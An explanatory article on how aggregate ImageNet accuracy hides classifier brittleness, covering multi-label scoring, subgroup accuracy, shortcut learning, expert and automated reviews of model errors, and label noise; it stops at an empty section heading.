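# Methods for finding brittleness in image classifiers beyond aggregate accuracy

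## What an accuracy figure leaves out

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names what is in it, choosing from a fixed list of classes such as "whippet", "fire engine" or, in a hospital, "pneumonia". Nearly all classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from example pictures. To measure how well one works, its developers run it on a test set, a collection of pictures not used in training, and compare each answer with the label recorded in the dataset. The classifier's aggregate accuracy is the share of all its answers that match the labels.

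An accuracy figure is easy to compute and compare, and most claims about progress in image recognition are based on it. But it doesn't show which images the classifier got wrong, and a correct answer counts the same whether the classifier relied on the animal or the snow behind it.

### ImageNet and its two measures

The best-known test set comes from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs sorted by nouns from an English dictionary database. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the subset now known as ImageNet-1k, which was used for a yearly competition. It has 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, 50 per class. The organisers kept the labels of another 100,000 images secret, so published accuracy figures usually come from the validation images,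 which serve as the test set in practice.

The competition ran from 2010 to 2017. Its main measure was top-5 error, the share of images whose recorded label is not among the classifier's five best guesses. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning entry's error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. Classifiers overtook people on this measure in 2015.

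ImageNet's makers typed the name of each class into image search engines, in English and in translation, and then paid crowd workers to confirm that each result contained an object of that class. The workers did not have to decide whether it was the main object or the only one, so a label indicates only that the object is in the picture. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated the whole validation set with trained annotators and found more than one valid class in a third of the images. One photograph with the original label "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone and a T-shirt, all of which are ImageNet classes.

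Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's first choice matches the single recorded label. If a photograph labelled "mouse" also shows a keyboard, the answer "keyboard" counts as an error. Multi-label accuracy accepts any label that people have judged valid for the image, so "keyboard" is then correct. The gap between the two measures can be large. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), in which an expert panel reviewed a model's errors one by one, started from a model with 89.5% top-1 accuracy and 96.3% multi-label accuracy. The multi-label figure covers only the 20,000 or so images for which earlier researchers had collected several labels.

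Collecting such labels takes a lot of work. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) used a group of models to propose labels and kept the recorded label wherever all the models agreed with it. That left 24,889 images for people to check. Five crowd workers saw each image with up to eight candidate labels and answered yes, no or maybe for each label.

Multi-label accuracy is closer to what most people mean by a right answer, but researchers do not all compute it the same way. Some images contain no ImageNet class. Volkov and colleagues leave these out, whereas Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, count every answer on them as correct. Such images made up 4.3% of the images in that study, so a model that is right on 80% of the rest would score 80.9%. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) drops the problematic images,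 accepts answers that reviewers marked "unclear", and averages the accuracies of the individual classes.

The measure is also lenient, because several answers can count as correct when a picture shows several objects. Volkov and colleagues tested how much this matters by cropping out 38,628 regions that each contain exactly one labelled object. The accuracy of EVA-02, the strongest supervised model they ran, fell from 91.4% on whole images to 77.8% on the crops. Lenient scoring may not explain the whole drop, since cropping also removes an object's surroundings.

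### Classifiers that match and classifiers that write

EVA-02 is a supervised classifier, meaning it was trained on labelled images of the same classes that appear in the test. Such a model outputs 1,000 scores, one for each class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. A vision-language model is trained on images and text together and can classify images without having seen ImageNet's training labels.

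Some vision-language models classify an image by matching it with text. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), converts the image into a list of numbers, does the same for a sentence about each class, such as "A photo of a whippet", and picks the class whose list points in the most similar direction. The sentence helps because a class name alone can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine. CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet, level with a well-known supervised model from 2015, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. In Volkov and colleagues' comparison, the largest SigLIP 2, a newer model of the matching type, agrees with the recorded label on 86.7% of images, against 91.3% for EVA-02.

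Chat models that accept pictures classify by writing an answer, which researchers must then match to a class. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model of this type, scores 72.5% in the same comparison. Part of the shortfall may come from how researchers ask the question. Kisel and colleagues gave the open model LLaVA-OneVision all 1,000 class names and asked for one. It scored 43.4% when they counted answers off the list as wrong, and 52.7% when they replaced each of those answers with the nearest class name. When they showed it the same photographs but let it name the object freely, then matched each answer to a class, it scored 62.0%. GPT-4o, however, did better with the list than without it, so no single way of asking is fair to every model.

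### Accuracy as a weighted mean

Suppose each test image belongs to exactly one subgroup, a set of images that share some property. Let w_g be the share of the test set that falls in subgroup g, and a_g the accuracy on that subgroup. Aggregate accuracy is then

A = Σ w_g × a_g

where the weights w_g add up to 1. Take a classifier that is right on 98% of daytime photographs, which make up 95% of the test set, and on 40% of night photographs, which make up the other 5%. Its aggregate accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.931 + 0.020 = 0.951, or 95.1%. A classifier that is right on 95.1% of the pictures in both subgroups gets the same score. Somebody who needs it at night would find that the first errs on 60 pictures in 100 and the second on about five.

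The same arithmetic can hide a decline in one subgroup. If the first classifier improves from 98% to 99% by day but drops from 40% to 21% at night, its aggregate accuracy is still 95.1%, because the one-point gain on the large subgroup offsets the nineteen-point loss on the small one. The aggregate also depends on the test set's mix of day and night photographs, which may differ from the mix users submit. If night photographs make up 30% of what users submit, the original classifier is right 80.6% of the time.

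Real classifiers also behave this way, though less starkly. Volkov and colleagues marked certain visual features in the 31,448 validation images that have exactly one valid label. The table gives the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a supervised model, and a mid-sized SigLIP 2 on the resulting subgroups.

| Subgroup | Images | Weight | EfficientNetV2 | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the features below | 28,507 | 90.6% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
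| Five or more objects of the class | 1,931 | 6.1% | 90.1% | 89.6% |
| Toy, drawing or other likeness | 410 | 1.3% | 79.0% | 84.9% |
| Text in the image gives the answer | 284 | 0.9% | 82.0% | 96.5% |
| Reflection in a mirror or water | 228 | 0.7% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| More than one of these features | 88 | 0.3% | 86.4% | 89.8% |
| All | 31,448 | 100% | 88.8% | 89.1% |

The models differ by a third of a point in overall accuracy. On images where the answer depends on reading text, they differ by more than 14 points, but these images count for only 0.9% of the total, so that gap adds just 0.13 points to the overall difference. Differences on small subgroups need to be interpreted with care, though. On the 88 images with several features, the models' scores differ by three images, which could easily be chance.

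Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, want a single classifier to do about as well on every group as the best rule available for that group alone. Checking this is difficult because a_g can't be computed for a subgroup that nobody has marked. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different from one another, and *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of this sort.

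### Brittleness, spurious cues and shortcuts

The problem is harder when the test set contains no images of the kind the classifier handles poorly. Those images then have zero weight in the overall accuracy, so the figure stays the same however badly the classifier does on them.

Brittleness is failure on images that differ from the usual ones in ways that do not confuse people. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes classifiers that do well on cows in pasture but miss cows on a beach. The likely cause is a spurious cue, something that often appears with a class in training images but is not part of it, such as grass for cows or snow for wolves. A decision rule that relies on a spurious cue is a shortcut. The paper compares this to how schoolchildren learn, giving the hypothetical example of a boy who memorizes a history chapter and outscores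 a classmate who understands the subject, because the exam is multiple choice.

They also made the shortcut easy to see in a small experiment, training a network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing when position no longer indicated the class, so it had learned position and not shape. At least three rules fit the training images: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three score high on a test set with the same arrangement, and adding more such images would not distinguish them.

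A classifier that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. Geirhos and colleagues report that it had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that grass is evidence for cows, that people also use context, and that the intended rule depends on what people want from the classifier. But they argue that missing context hurts people's performance much less than the classifier's. Whether a cue does harm depends on whether it will still be present when the classifier is in use, and a test set drawn from the same source as the training images cannot show that.

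### Looking past the number

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) warns that aggregate scores can disguise poor performance on minority subgroups and so help justify deploying a system. It lists remedies including error analysis, separate results for each subgroup, and purpose-built test items. Researchers studying image classifiers have looked past the aggregate in three main ways. They examine misclassified images individually to work out what went wrong. They build or collect test images that are unusual for their class yet easy for people, so that the evaluation covers pictures the ordinary test set lacks. They also examine what a decision was based on, often with a heatmap, which marks the parts of an image that most affected the answer and can reveal a shortcut even when every answer is correct.

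Reading errors takes the least effort of these, and engineers do it routinely. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a handbook for people who build such systems, Andrew Ng (2022) imagines a cat detector with a 10% error rate that mistakes some dogs for cats. A colleague proposes spending a month on the dog problem. Before agreeing, Ng would look at 100 images that the detector got wrong and mark the apparent causes of each error in a spreadsheet, adding columns as new causes appear. An image can have more than one cause, such as a blurry picture of a lion in the rain. In Ng's example, 8% of the errors involve dogs, 43% involve lions or other great cats, and 61% involve blurry pictures. At a minute per image, the job takes under two hours.

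The tally gives an upper limit on how much a repair can improve accuracy. If the error rate is e and a cause accounts for a share s of the errors, removing that cause completely lowers the error rate by e × s. With e at 10% and dogs accounting for 5 of the 100 sampled errors, the limit is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or half a percentage point, which would raise accuracy from 90% to 90.5%. If dogs accounted for 50 of the errors, the limit would be five points and the month of work might be worthwhile. Because these figures come from a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so the limit could be a little over one point.

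An afternoon's tally can also distinguish two classifiers that have the same weighted mean accuracy but whose errors are distributed differently across subgroups. The classifier that fails at night has an error rate of 4.9%, and night photographs account for 3.0 points of that, so about 61 of 100 sampled errors would be night photographs. For the classifier with the same accuracy in both subgroups, the expected number is five.

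Some errors come from incorrect labels, and Ng records these in a separate column. He also warns against studying every available image, because engineers soon tune their system to the errors they have seen. With 5,000 images and a 20% error rate, he would examine a random 500, which should contain about 100 errors, and keep the other 4,500 unseen as a check.

However, the ceiling is measured in aggregate accuracy, which counts every error equally, so a rare cause of error gets a low ceiling even if its consequences are serious. Ng gives the example of a cat app whose more accurate classifier occasionally lets pornographic pictures through. He would change the measure there, because the worse classifier scores higher on accuracy. A tally of errors also leaves out correct answers, including those reached for the wrong reason, such as when a classifier recognises a wolf by the snow.

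## An expert panel reads every mistake of two ImageNet models

In Ng's method, one engineer sorts about 100 errors by eye in a spreadsheet. Vasudevan and four colleagues from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, together reviewed every error of a strong ImageNet classifier and debated the doubtful ones.

Their classifier, ViT-3B, has about three billion parameters, the numbers that a neural network adjusts during training. It learned from a far larger image collection before its final training on ImageNet. On the 20,000 validation images with multi-label annotations, 676 of its answers matched none of the accepted labels.

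### How the panel reached its verdicts

The accepted labels came from *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020). Its panel had judged only the predictions of about 70 models, so the scoring counted any answer that none of those models gave as an error. ViT-3B gave 221 such answers.

All five members of the new panel reviewed each of the 221 cases. Their screen showed the image, the model's answer and its confidence, the accepted labels, and the answers that the earlier panel had rejected. ImageNet's class names are often vague, so the reviewers used a class's validation images, rather than a dictionary, to decide what it covers. The "bakery" class, for example, includes pictures of a single cake, because ImageNet has no class for cakes. They also merged a few classes that overlap almost entirely, such as "missile" and "projectile missile".

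Some verdicts required outside research. In one case, the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no other sign of being one. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of that city's taxis and found the same car model and licence plate design, so they accepted the answer.

Each reviewer voted on whether the model's answer was correct, wrong or unclear, and the panel discussed every image on which the votes differed. Sometimes one person had noticed a detail that the other four had missed, which changed the outcome. The panel then decided by majority, and a tie counted as "unclear". In 140 of the 221 cases, the panel found that the model was right or the recorded label was wrong, which left 536 mistakes.

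In a second round, the panel re-examined all 536, including those the earlier panel had rejected, and ended with 378 mistakes. Multi-label accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. The 298 dismissed cases include unclear images and images with a faulty recorded label as well as correct answers, so the paper slightly overstates the result when it says that nearly half of the supposed mistakes were not mistakes at all.

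The panel's review can also only lower a model's error count. When a recorded label is wrong and the model gives the same wrong answer, the image counts as correct and never reaches the panel, as Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge. Reviewing the answers counted as correct would probably have revealed some additional errors.

### Four categories and two degrees of severity

After reading many of the mistakes, the reviewers settled on four categories and put each of the 378 into one of them.

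| Category | What happened | Example | Mistakes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | The model confused two similar classes | A wall clock, answer "sundial" | 242 | 64.0% |
| Out-of-vocabulary | The image shows something with no ImageNet class, and the model named a similar class | A chinchilla, answer "hamster" | 54 | 14.3% |
| Spurious correlation | The named object is absent, though its usual surroundings may be present | A desk with a mouse and monitor, answer "desktop computer" | 52 | 13.8% |
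| Non-prototypical | An unusual example of its class resembles another class | A stove, answer "hamper" | 30 | 7.9% |

The recorded label of the chinchilla picture is "syringe", which is also in the photograph. A person who had to choose from a list without chinchillas might well say "hamster" too, so the mistake is partly due to the list.

The spurious correlation category also includes answers that resemble the true class in neither appearance nor meaning, even when no misleading cue is obvious. The reviewers inferred the cause from the picture. They did not remove the monitor from the desk to see whether the answer changed, so spurious correlation is a plausible but untested explanation of the error.

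Vasudevan and colleagues checked the categories against WordNet, the dictionary database from which ImageNet takes its classes. WordNet arranges nouns in a tree, with "dog" above the individual breeds. The panel had called 80.9% of mistakes fine-grained when the model's answer and the accepted label shared a parent in the tree, and 54.3% when they shared only a great-grandparent. The tree is an imperfect guide, since "goblet" and "vase" are four steps apart in it and the panel still considered that confusion fine-grained.

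The reviewers also looked for pairs of classes that the model confused repeatedly, and found no consistent pattern. Most pairs came up once or twice. The two most frequent, American chameleon with green lizard and Madagascar cat with indri, came up five times each. By Ng's ceiling arithmetic, eliminating either confusion would fix at most five images in 20,000, or 0.025 percentage points of accuracy. Collecting better training pictures for a handful of classes would therefore improve this model's accuracy only slightly.

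Severity was a separate judgement. A major mistake is one that a person who understands the class definitions would find obviously wrong, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for pieces of dough. A minor mistake is subtler, such as naming a kuvasz, a large white dog, as a Great Pyrenees, which is another large white dog. The panel rated 40.7% of the mistakes as major. This is a share of the 378 that survived the review, about 154 images. Measured against the original 676 it is 23%, and against all 20,000 images it is 0.8%. (A flow chart in Vasudevan and colleagues' published version has slightly different totals, with 155 major mistakes out of 382.)

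The reviewers acknowledged that these ratings depend on their own view of the world and that none of them is an expert on dogs or other animals.

### A second model, new photographs and a human rival

The panel repeated the exercise on Greedy Soups, a model made by averaging the parameters of several trained networks. Its top-1 accuracy was 90.9%, against 89.5% for ViT-3B. On the corrected labels it made 341 apparent mistakes, but nobody had yet judged 198 of its answers. The panel accepted 82 of these and found the image or its label problematic in another 10, which left 249 mistakes. The review alone raised the model's multi-label accuracy from 98.1% to 98.6%. Multi-label accuracy will underrate any new model in the same way until people review its unfamiliar answers.

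The mix of mistakes was much the same. Fine-grained errors made up 69.1%, out-of-vocabulary errors 10.4%, spurious correlations 12.9% and non-prototypical images 7.6%. Major mistakes made up 35.7%, compared with 40.7% for ViT-3B, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

ImageNetV2 is a newer test set whose makers followed ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could. ViT-3B made more than 900 unreviewed errors on it. The panel sampled 100 of these, dismissed 47, and rated 41.5% of the remaining 53 as major. The results from the first test set therefore seem to carry over to new photographs of the same kind, though 53 mistakes is a small sample.

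Shankar and colleagues had trained five people to label images with all 1,000 classes and tested them on 1,000 validation images. To compare the models with a person, Vasudevan and colleagues rescored the most accurate person's answers using the corrected labels.

| | All classes | Organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Best human labeller | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

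Both models beat the person overall because they were better at identifying animals and plants. The person was slightly better on objects, but the lead over Greedy Soups was two images at most. In 2020, Shankar and colleagues found that human labellers were four percentage points more accurate than the best model on ImageNet's object classes, so most of that gap had closed in two years.

The totals also don't show that people and models fail on different images. ViT-3B correctly classified the only four images that all the human labellers got wrong, but misclassified some that they all got right.

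### Tracing two mistakes to the training images

To find out where the puzzling answers came from, Vasudevan and colleagues searched the training set for images similar to the ones the model got wrong. They used a version of ViT-3B from before its final training on ImageNet to convert each image into a list of numbers. For each mistake, they then retrieved the ten training images with the closest lists.

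In one case, the model predicted "dishwasher" for an image that contained none. Eight of the ten nearest training images showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view. ImageNet's makers probably labelled these images "dishwasher". If so, the model learned the mistake from its training labels. In another case, the model predicted "shovel" for a hammer standing upright outdoors. All ten of the nearest training images showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and the validation set has no other hammer in that position or even outdoors.

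These neighbours make a shortcut plausible but do not prove it, since two images can be similar without one having caused the model's answer to the other. A direct test would be to retrain the model without the misleading pictures and check whether it still predicts "dishwasher".

The team did run a test of this kind for a different problem. In the same search, they found that 797 validation images, 1.6% of the total, have exact copies in the training set, all with different labels from the originals. When the researchers removed the copies and retrained ViT-3B, its top-1 accuracy on the affected images rose from 42.5% to 45.1%, but its accuracy on the whole validation set hardly changed. One reason may be that many of the conflicting labels were both valid. Of the 331 training copies the researchers could check, 219 had a label that multi-label scoring would accept.

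### ImageNet-M

Most of the mistakes that remain on ImageNet are debatable, so a small gain in accuracy may reflect only better guesses about dog breeds. Vasudevan and colleagues wanted a test of only obvious errors, on which a perfect score should be possible. They started with the 155 images on which ViT-3B made major mistakes and ran three more models on them: Greedy Soups, CoCa (a vision-language model not trained on ImageNet's labels), and a model first trained on Instagram pictures. They kept the 68 images on which at least three of the four models made a major mistake and named the set ImageNet-M.

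Vasudevan and colleagues sort these obvious mistakes into 36 fine-grained mistakes, 15 spurious correlations, 12 out-of-vocabulary mistakes and 5 non-prototypical images. Confusing two similar classes can therefore still be an obvious mistake.

ViT-3B scores zero on ImageNet-M by construction. Of the 68 images, the Instagram model got 9 right, Greedy Soups 19 and CoCa 24, although CoCa had the lowest multi-label accuracy of the four models. The selection allowed at most one model to be right on any image, so all four failed on the remaining 16.

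Models that played no part in selecting the images give more informative scores. Most older ones, from AlexNet, the 2012 competition winner, to the networks of the following years, got between 10 and 25 of the 68 images right. A version of CoCa that was trained further on ImageNet and reached 91.0% top-1 accuracy got 42. That result dates from 2022, and no newer score seems to be available, so it is unclear how 2026 models would do. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, includes the images with its multi-label version of ImageNet, so anyone with a current model could test it on them.

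A score out of 68 is imprecise. A model with 42 correct answers could plausibly have an underlying accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 73%. Vasudevan and colleagues advise against treating ImageNet-M as a leaderboard and recommend reading the errors again. In their example, a model that gets 40 images right and makes only borderline mistakes on the rest could be a better choice for some uses than one that gets 55 right but makes 13 major mistakes.

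### A program that sorts the mistakes

It is slow for five people to review hundreds of pictures, and they would have to start again for every new model. Momchil Peychev and three colleagues at ETH Zurich wrote a program to sort the mistakes and applied it to 962 models in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*. Collecting the models' answers took six days on one graphics card, and sorting them took less than a day more.

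The program first sets aside answers that are acceptable because two classes overlap or because the image has several valid labels. It then tries the panel's four categories in a fixed order and assigns the first that fits.

- **Fine-grained.** The researchers sorted most of the 1,000 classes into 161 groups that an untrained person could confuse. If the model's answer and an accepted label are in the same group, the mistake is fine-grained.
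- **Out-of-vocabulary.** The program retrieves the ten most similar training images. If one of them has a label from the same group as the model's answer, the program draws up a list of candidate names from WordNet, some of which are not ImageNet classes. CLIP then picks the name that best matches the picture. If that name is outside ImageNet, the mistake is out-of-vocabulary.
- **Non-prototypical.** The program looks the image up in the panel's own list.
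- **Spurious correlation.** The program checks whether the answer and an accepted label appeared together in at least two other ImageNet pictures. "Ski" for a picture of a ski mask in the Alps would be an example.

The remaining errors are "model failures", which Peychev and colleagues regard as the most severe type. They thus call an error "severe" when the program finds no explanation for it, whereas the panel calls one "major" when a person would find the answer obviously wrong.

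The table compares how the panel and the program sorted ViT-3B's 378 mistakes. Each row is one of the panel's categories, and the last three columns show how many of the mistakes in that row the program put in the same category, put in a different one, or could not explain.

| Panel's category | Mistakes | Same category | Different category | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 242 | 192 | 25 | 25 |
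| Out-of-vocabulary | 54 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 7 | 22 | 23 |
| Non-prototypical | 30 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| All | 378 | 231 | 85 | 62 |

The program explained 316 of the mistakes and agreed with the panel on 231 of those, or 73.1%. Agreement was 74.1% for Greedy Soups. Peychev and colleagues take this as evidence that the program aligns well with human judgement.

But the 73.1% agreement is an aggregate, and one category dominates it. The panel labelled 217 of the 316 mistakes fine-grained, so a program that always gave that label would have agreed with the panel on 69%. The agreement on non-prototypical images isn't independent evidence either, because the program copies the panel's list of them. The program and the panel rarely agreed on spurious correlations. The program identified only 7 of the 52 mistakes that the panel attributed to them, and the panel had put 24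 of the 31 mistakes that the program labelled spurious in other categories. For Greedy Soups, the program identified 8 of the panel's 32.

Some of this follows from the program's design. It checks for spurious correlation last, so a mistake that also fits a milder category is placed there instead. It also detects only cues that are themselves ImageNet classes, so it can't detect that a hammer was labeled "shovel" because it was standing upright outdoors. Peychev and colleagues checked the 85 disagreements by hand and found the panel's category clearly better in only 32, though they were judging their own program.

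The fine-grained category is therefore fairly dependable, but the share of spurious correlations is not. The panel and the program agree on that label for 7 of the 378 mistakes (2%), and at least one of them applies it to 76 (20%). The panel's 13.8% is one group's estimate within that range, and without a second panel we can't tell how closely another five people would have agreed with it.

### The case for trusting accuracy

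Peychev and colleagues had enough models to study how the mix of mistakes changes as accuracy rises. More accurate models made fewer mistakes, and a smaller share of those mistakes was unexplained, so they conclude that accuracy, if anything, understates progress. For example, if a model's error rate falls from 10% to 5% while the unexplained share falls from 40% to 20%, total errors halve but unexplained errors drop by three quarters, from 4% of images to 1%. For the best models, the program could explain up to 85% of the mistakes that remained under multi-label scoring.

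Models improved especially quickly on pictures of artefacts once they passed about 80% top-1 accuracy. At equal accuracy, models trained on larger image collections tended to have fewer unexplained failures, while the type of network made little difference.

On artefacts, however, the share of mistakes that the program attributes to spurious correlation grows as models get better, up to 15%. The number of such mistakes may not have grown, because other types may have shrunk faster. Still, this type of error is the most relevant to brittleness, and higher accuracy seems to reduce it more slowly than the rest. The trend is uncertain because the program has a weak record on this category.

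Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) offer a broader defence in *Accuracy on the Line*. They asked whether a model's accuracy on ordinary test images predicts its accuracy on images from a different source. They trained many kinds of model on the same data, measured each model's accuracy on both sets of images and plotted one against the other. The project involved more than 3,000 models and 100,000 tests.

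For many pairs of test sets, the points fell almost exactly on a line. Across 219 models, accuracy on ImageNet accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2. The figure was 98.4% for satellite photographs from later years, with accuracy measured in the worst-performing region. Models usually did worse on the new images, but by a predictable amount. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line. Even simple methods from before the era of neural networks fell on the same line.

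The lines are straightest when the axes use a rescaled accuracy, Φ⁻¹(accuracy). Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹ converts 50% to 0, 84% to 1 and 97.7% to 2. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line appears. Imagine two classes of images as two clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A classifier that separates them with a flat boundary has a direction θ at right angles to the boundary, and its accuracy satisfies

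Φ⁻¹(acc) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

Now let the images change. The centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes γσ. Putting these into the same formula gives the accuracy on the new images:

Φ⁻¹(acc′) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ/‖θ‖

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second depends on how much of the change lies along the classifier's direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term is close to zero, and its typical size shrinks as 1/√d. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 84% accuracy on the old images would get about 76% on the new ones, and one with 97.7% would still do better, at about 92%.

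### Where the line breaks

The argument requires Δ to be independent of θ. If someone picks the new images with knowledge of the classifiers, the second term can be large, and Miller and colleagues note that the relationship may then no longer hold. ImageNet-M is such a set, because its makers chose images that ViT-3B had misclassified. ViT-3B scores zero on it, while networks that are far less accurate overall get 10 or more images right.

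The line can also fail when nobody has picked the images with a model in mind. Miller and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from another hospital, which differed in staining and imaging. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new one. The new hospital could not have used the original accuracy to choose among them. The line also fitted poorly for small photographs with random noise added to every pixel, accounting for only 44% of the variation. This rose to 93% when the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, as their theoretical model predicts.

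Later studies disagree on whether models with higher ImageNet accuracy are also more robust. *ImageNet-D* (2024) tested 25 models on difficult images made with an image generator. Accuracy on these images rose with accuracy on ImageNet, though every model scored more than 16 points lower on them. *PUG* (2023) used realistic computer-rendered scenes, in which researchers control each object's pose, size, setting and camera angle, and found no statistically significant relationship between ImageNet accuracy and robustness. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the correlation can turn negative, with more accurate models doing worse on new data, when the training data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features. They report that the same can happen when models rely on shortcuts.

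Miller and colleagues reject the idea that researchers should work only on ordinary accuracy. They propose ordinary accuracy as a baseline, so a method claimed to make models more robust should produce a model that lies above the line.

### Do better models fix the major errors first?

Vasudevan and colleagues found no statistical evidence that severe errors fall faster than the total, which appears to contradict the ETH finding. Much of the conflict comes from sample size, because the panel rated the severity of all mistakes for only two models, whose top-1 accuracies are 1.4 points apart. Between ViT-3B and Greedy Soups, major mistakes fell 42%, from about 154 to 89, while minor ones fell 29%, from about 224 to 160. This is the same direction as Peychev's result, but the samples are too small to settle the matter. The share of mistakes rated major fell by about five points, and the data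 are compatible with anything from a rise of nearly 3 points to a drop of nearly 13. For the same two models, the program's unexplained failures fell from 62 to 29.

The two measures also cover different mistakes. The program classifies every fine-grained confusion as minor, but more than half of the obvious blunders in ImageNet-M are fine-grained. A model could therefore have no unexplained failures and still make many of those blunders.

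We also can't predict from a reliable trend in total errors which images a model will get wrong. Greedy Soups correctly classified 209 images that ViT-3B got wrong, but it made 170 apparent mistakes on images that ViT-3B got right. The panel later decided that 92 apparent mistakes were not errors, but even if all 92 were among these 170, at least 78 new mistakes remain. Someone who had learned to work around ViT-3B's errors would have to review Greedy Soups' errors too after switching to it, even though it is more accurate.

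## How many recorded mistakes are errors in the labels

Vasudevan's panel judged that 298 of ViT-3B's 676 apparent mistakes were not mistakes, so faulty or incomplete labels may account for a large part of a classifier's error rate. Other teams have studied this on a larger scale by paying crowd workers to judge the mistakes or by relabelling the whole test set.

### Five crowd workers for every mistake

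Stock and Cisse (2017) tested four supervised classifiers in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*. For each classifier, they collected every validation image on which the top prediction differed from the recorded label. ResNet-101 had a top-1 error of 22.69%, or about 11,300 images.

For each image, Stock and Cisse asked five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, "Is class C relevant for this image", where C was the classifier's answer. They accepted only workers with Amazon's "master" rating, and counted the classifier as correct if at least four of the five said yes.

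| Classifier | Top-1 error, recorded labels | Top-1 error after review | Mistakes dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 31.39% | 17.93% | 43% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.53% | 14.37% | 44% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.85% | 10.87% | 52% |
| ResNet-101 | 22.69% | 9.47% | 58% |

The last two classifiers had almost the same error on the recorded labels but differed by 1.4 points after the review. The result also depends on the four-of-five rule. All five workers accepted ResNet-101's answer for 39.76% of its recorded mistakes, so requiring all five to agree would have put its error at 13.7%.

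### Does the question invite a yes?

"Relevant" is a loose word, because a racket is relevant to a picture of a tennis match even if none is in view. The workers also saw only one class name. *Are we done with ImageNet?* identifies this as a fault in how ImageNet's makers collected the original labels, because a name that looks plausible alone can look wrong beside a better one. The recorded labels include "quill" for a feather boa and "passenger car" for a school bus. Stock and Cisse used much the same procedure, but with the classifier's answer instead of the search term.

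The researchers checked the workers by judging more than 500 of the questions themselves, and found almost no false positives among answers that four or five workers had accepted. They did not ask workers about classes already known to be wrong, which would have shown how readily workers say yes.

In another experiment, Stock and Cisse altered photographs from 20 classes with tiny changes designed to make ResNet-101 fail, and its accuracy fell from 77.31% to 7.96%. Workers who checked its answers still agreed with 22.01% of them. Some of these answers were reasonable, such as "ambulance" for a jeep with a red cross on it. But agreement rose to 30.80% when workers saw only the eight image regions that most supported the answer, and Stock and Cisse note that these fragments sometimes made a wrong answer look plausible.

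Asking workers a stricter question reduces the measured error rate by less. *Are we done with ImageNet?* showed workers several candidate labels together and told them to say yes only if they were 95% sure. The paper's own ResNet-101 had an error rate of 22.6% on the recorded labels and 16.3% on the new ones, compared with 9.47% in the crowd study. The stricter labels probably miss some valid answers, since a simple majority vote of the workers recovered only 71.8% of the labels that experts had accepted on a sample of images. ResNet-101's real error rate is probably between 9.47% and 16.3%.

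In a follow-up study, the same team showed workers a classifier's answer, the labels that counted as correct, and example pictures of those classes. Workers decided whether the answer was a clear mistake, not a mistake, or undecidable. More accurate classifiers made fewer clear mistakes. Workers still judged many supposed mistakes to be correct, especially when answers were scored against the recorded labels. The team concludes that its new labels removed more than half of the labelling mistakes.

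A noticeable share of cases remained undecidable under both sets of labels, mostly because the workers couldn't tell similar classes apart. In Stock and Cisse's study, workers who couldn't tell had to choose yes or no, and the word "relevant" gave them little reason to say no.

### New labels for all 50,000 images

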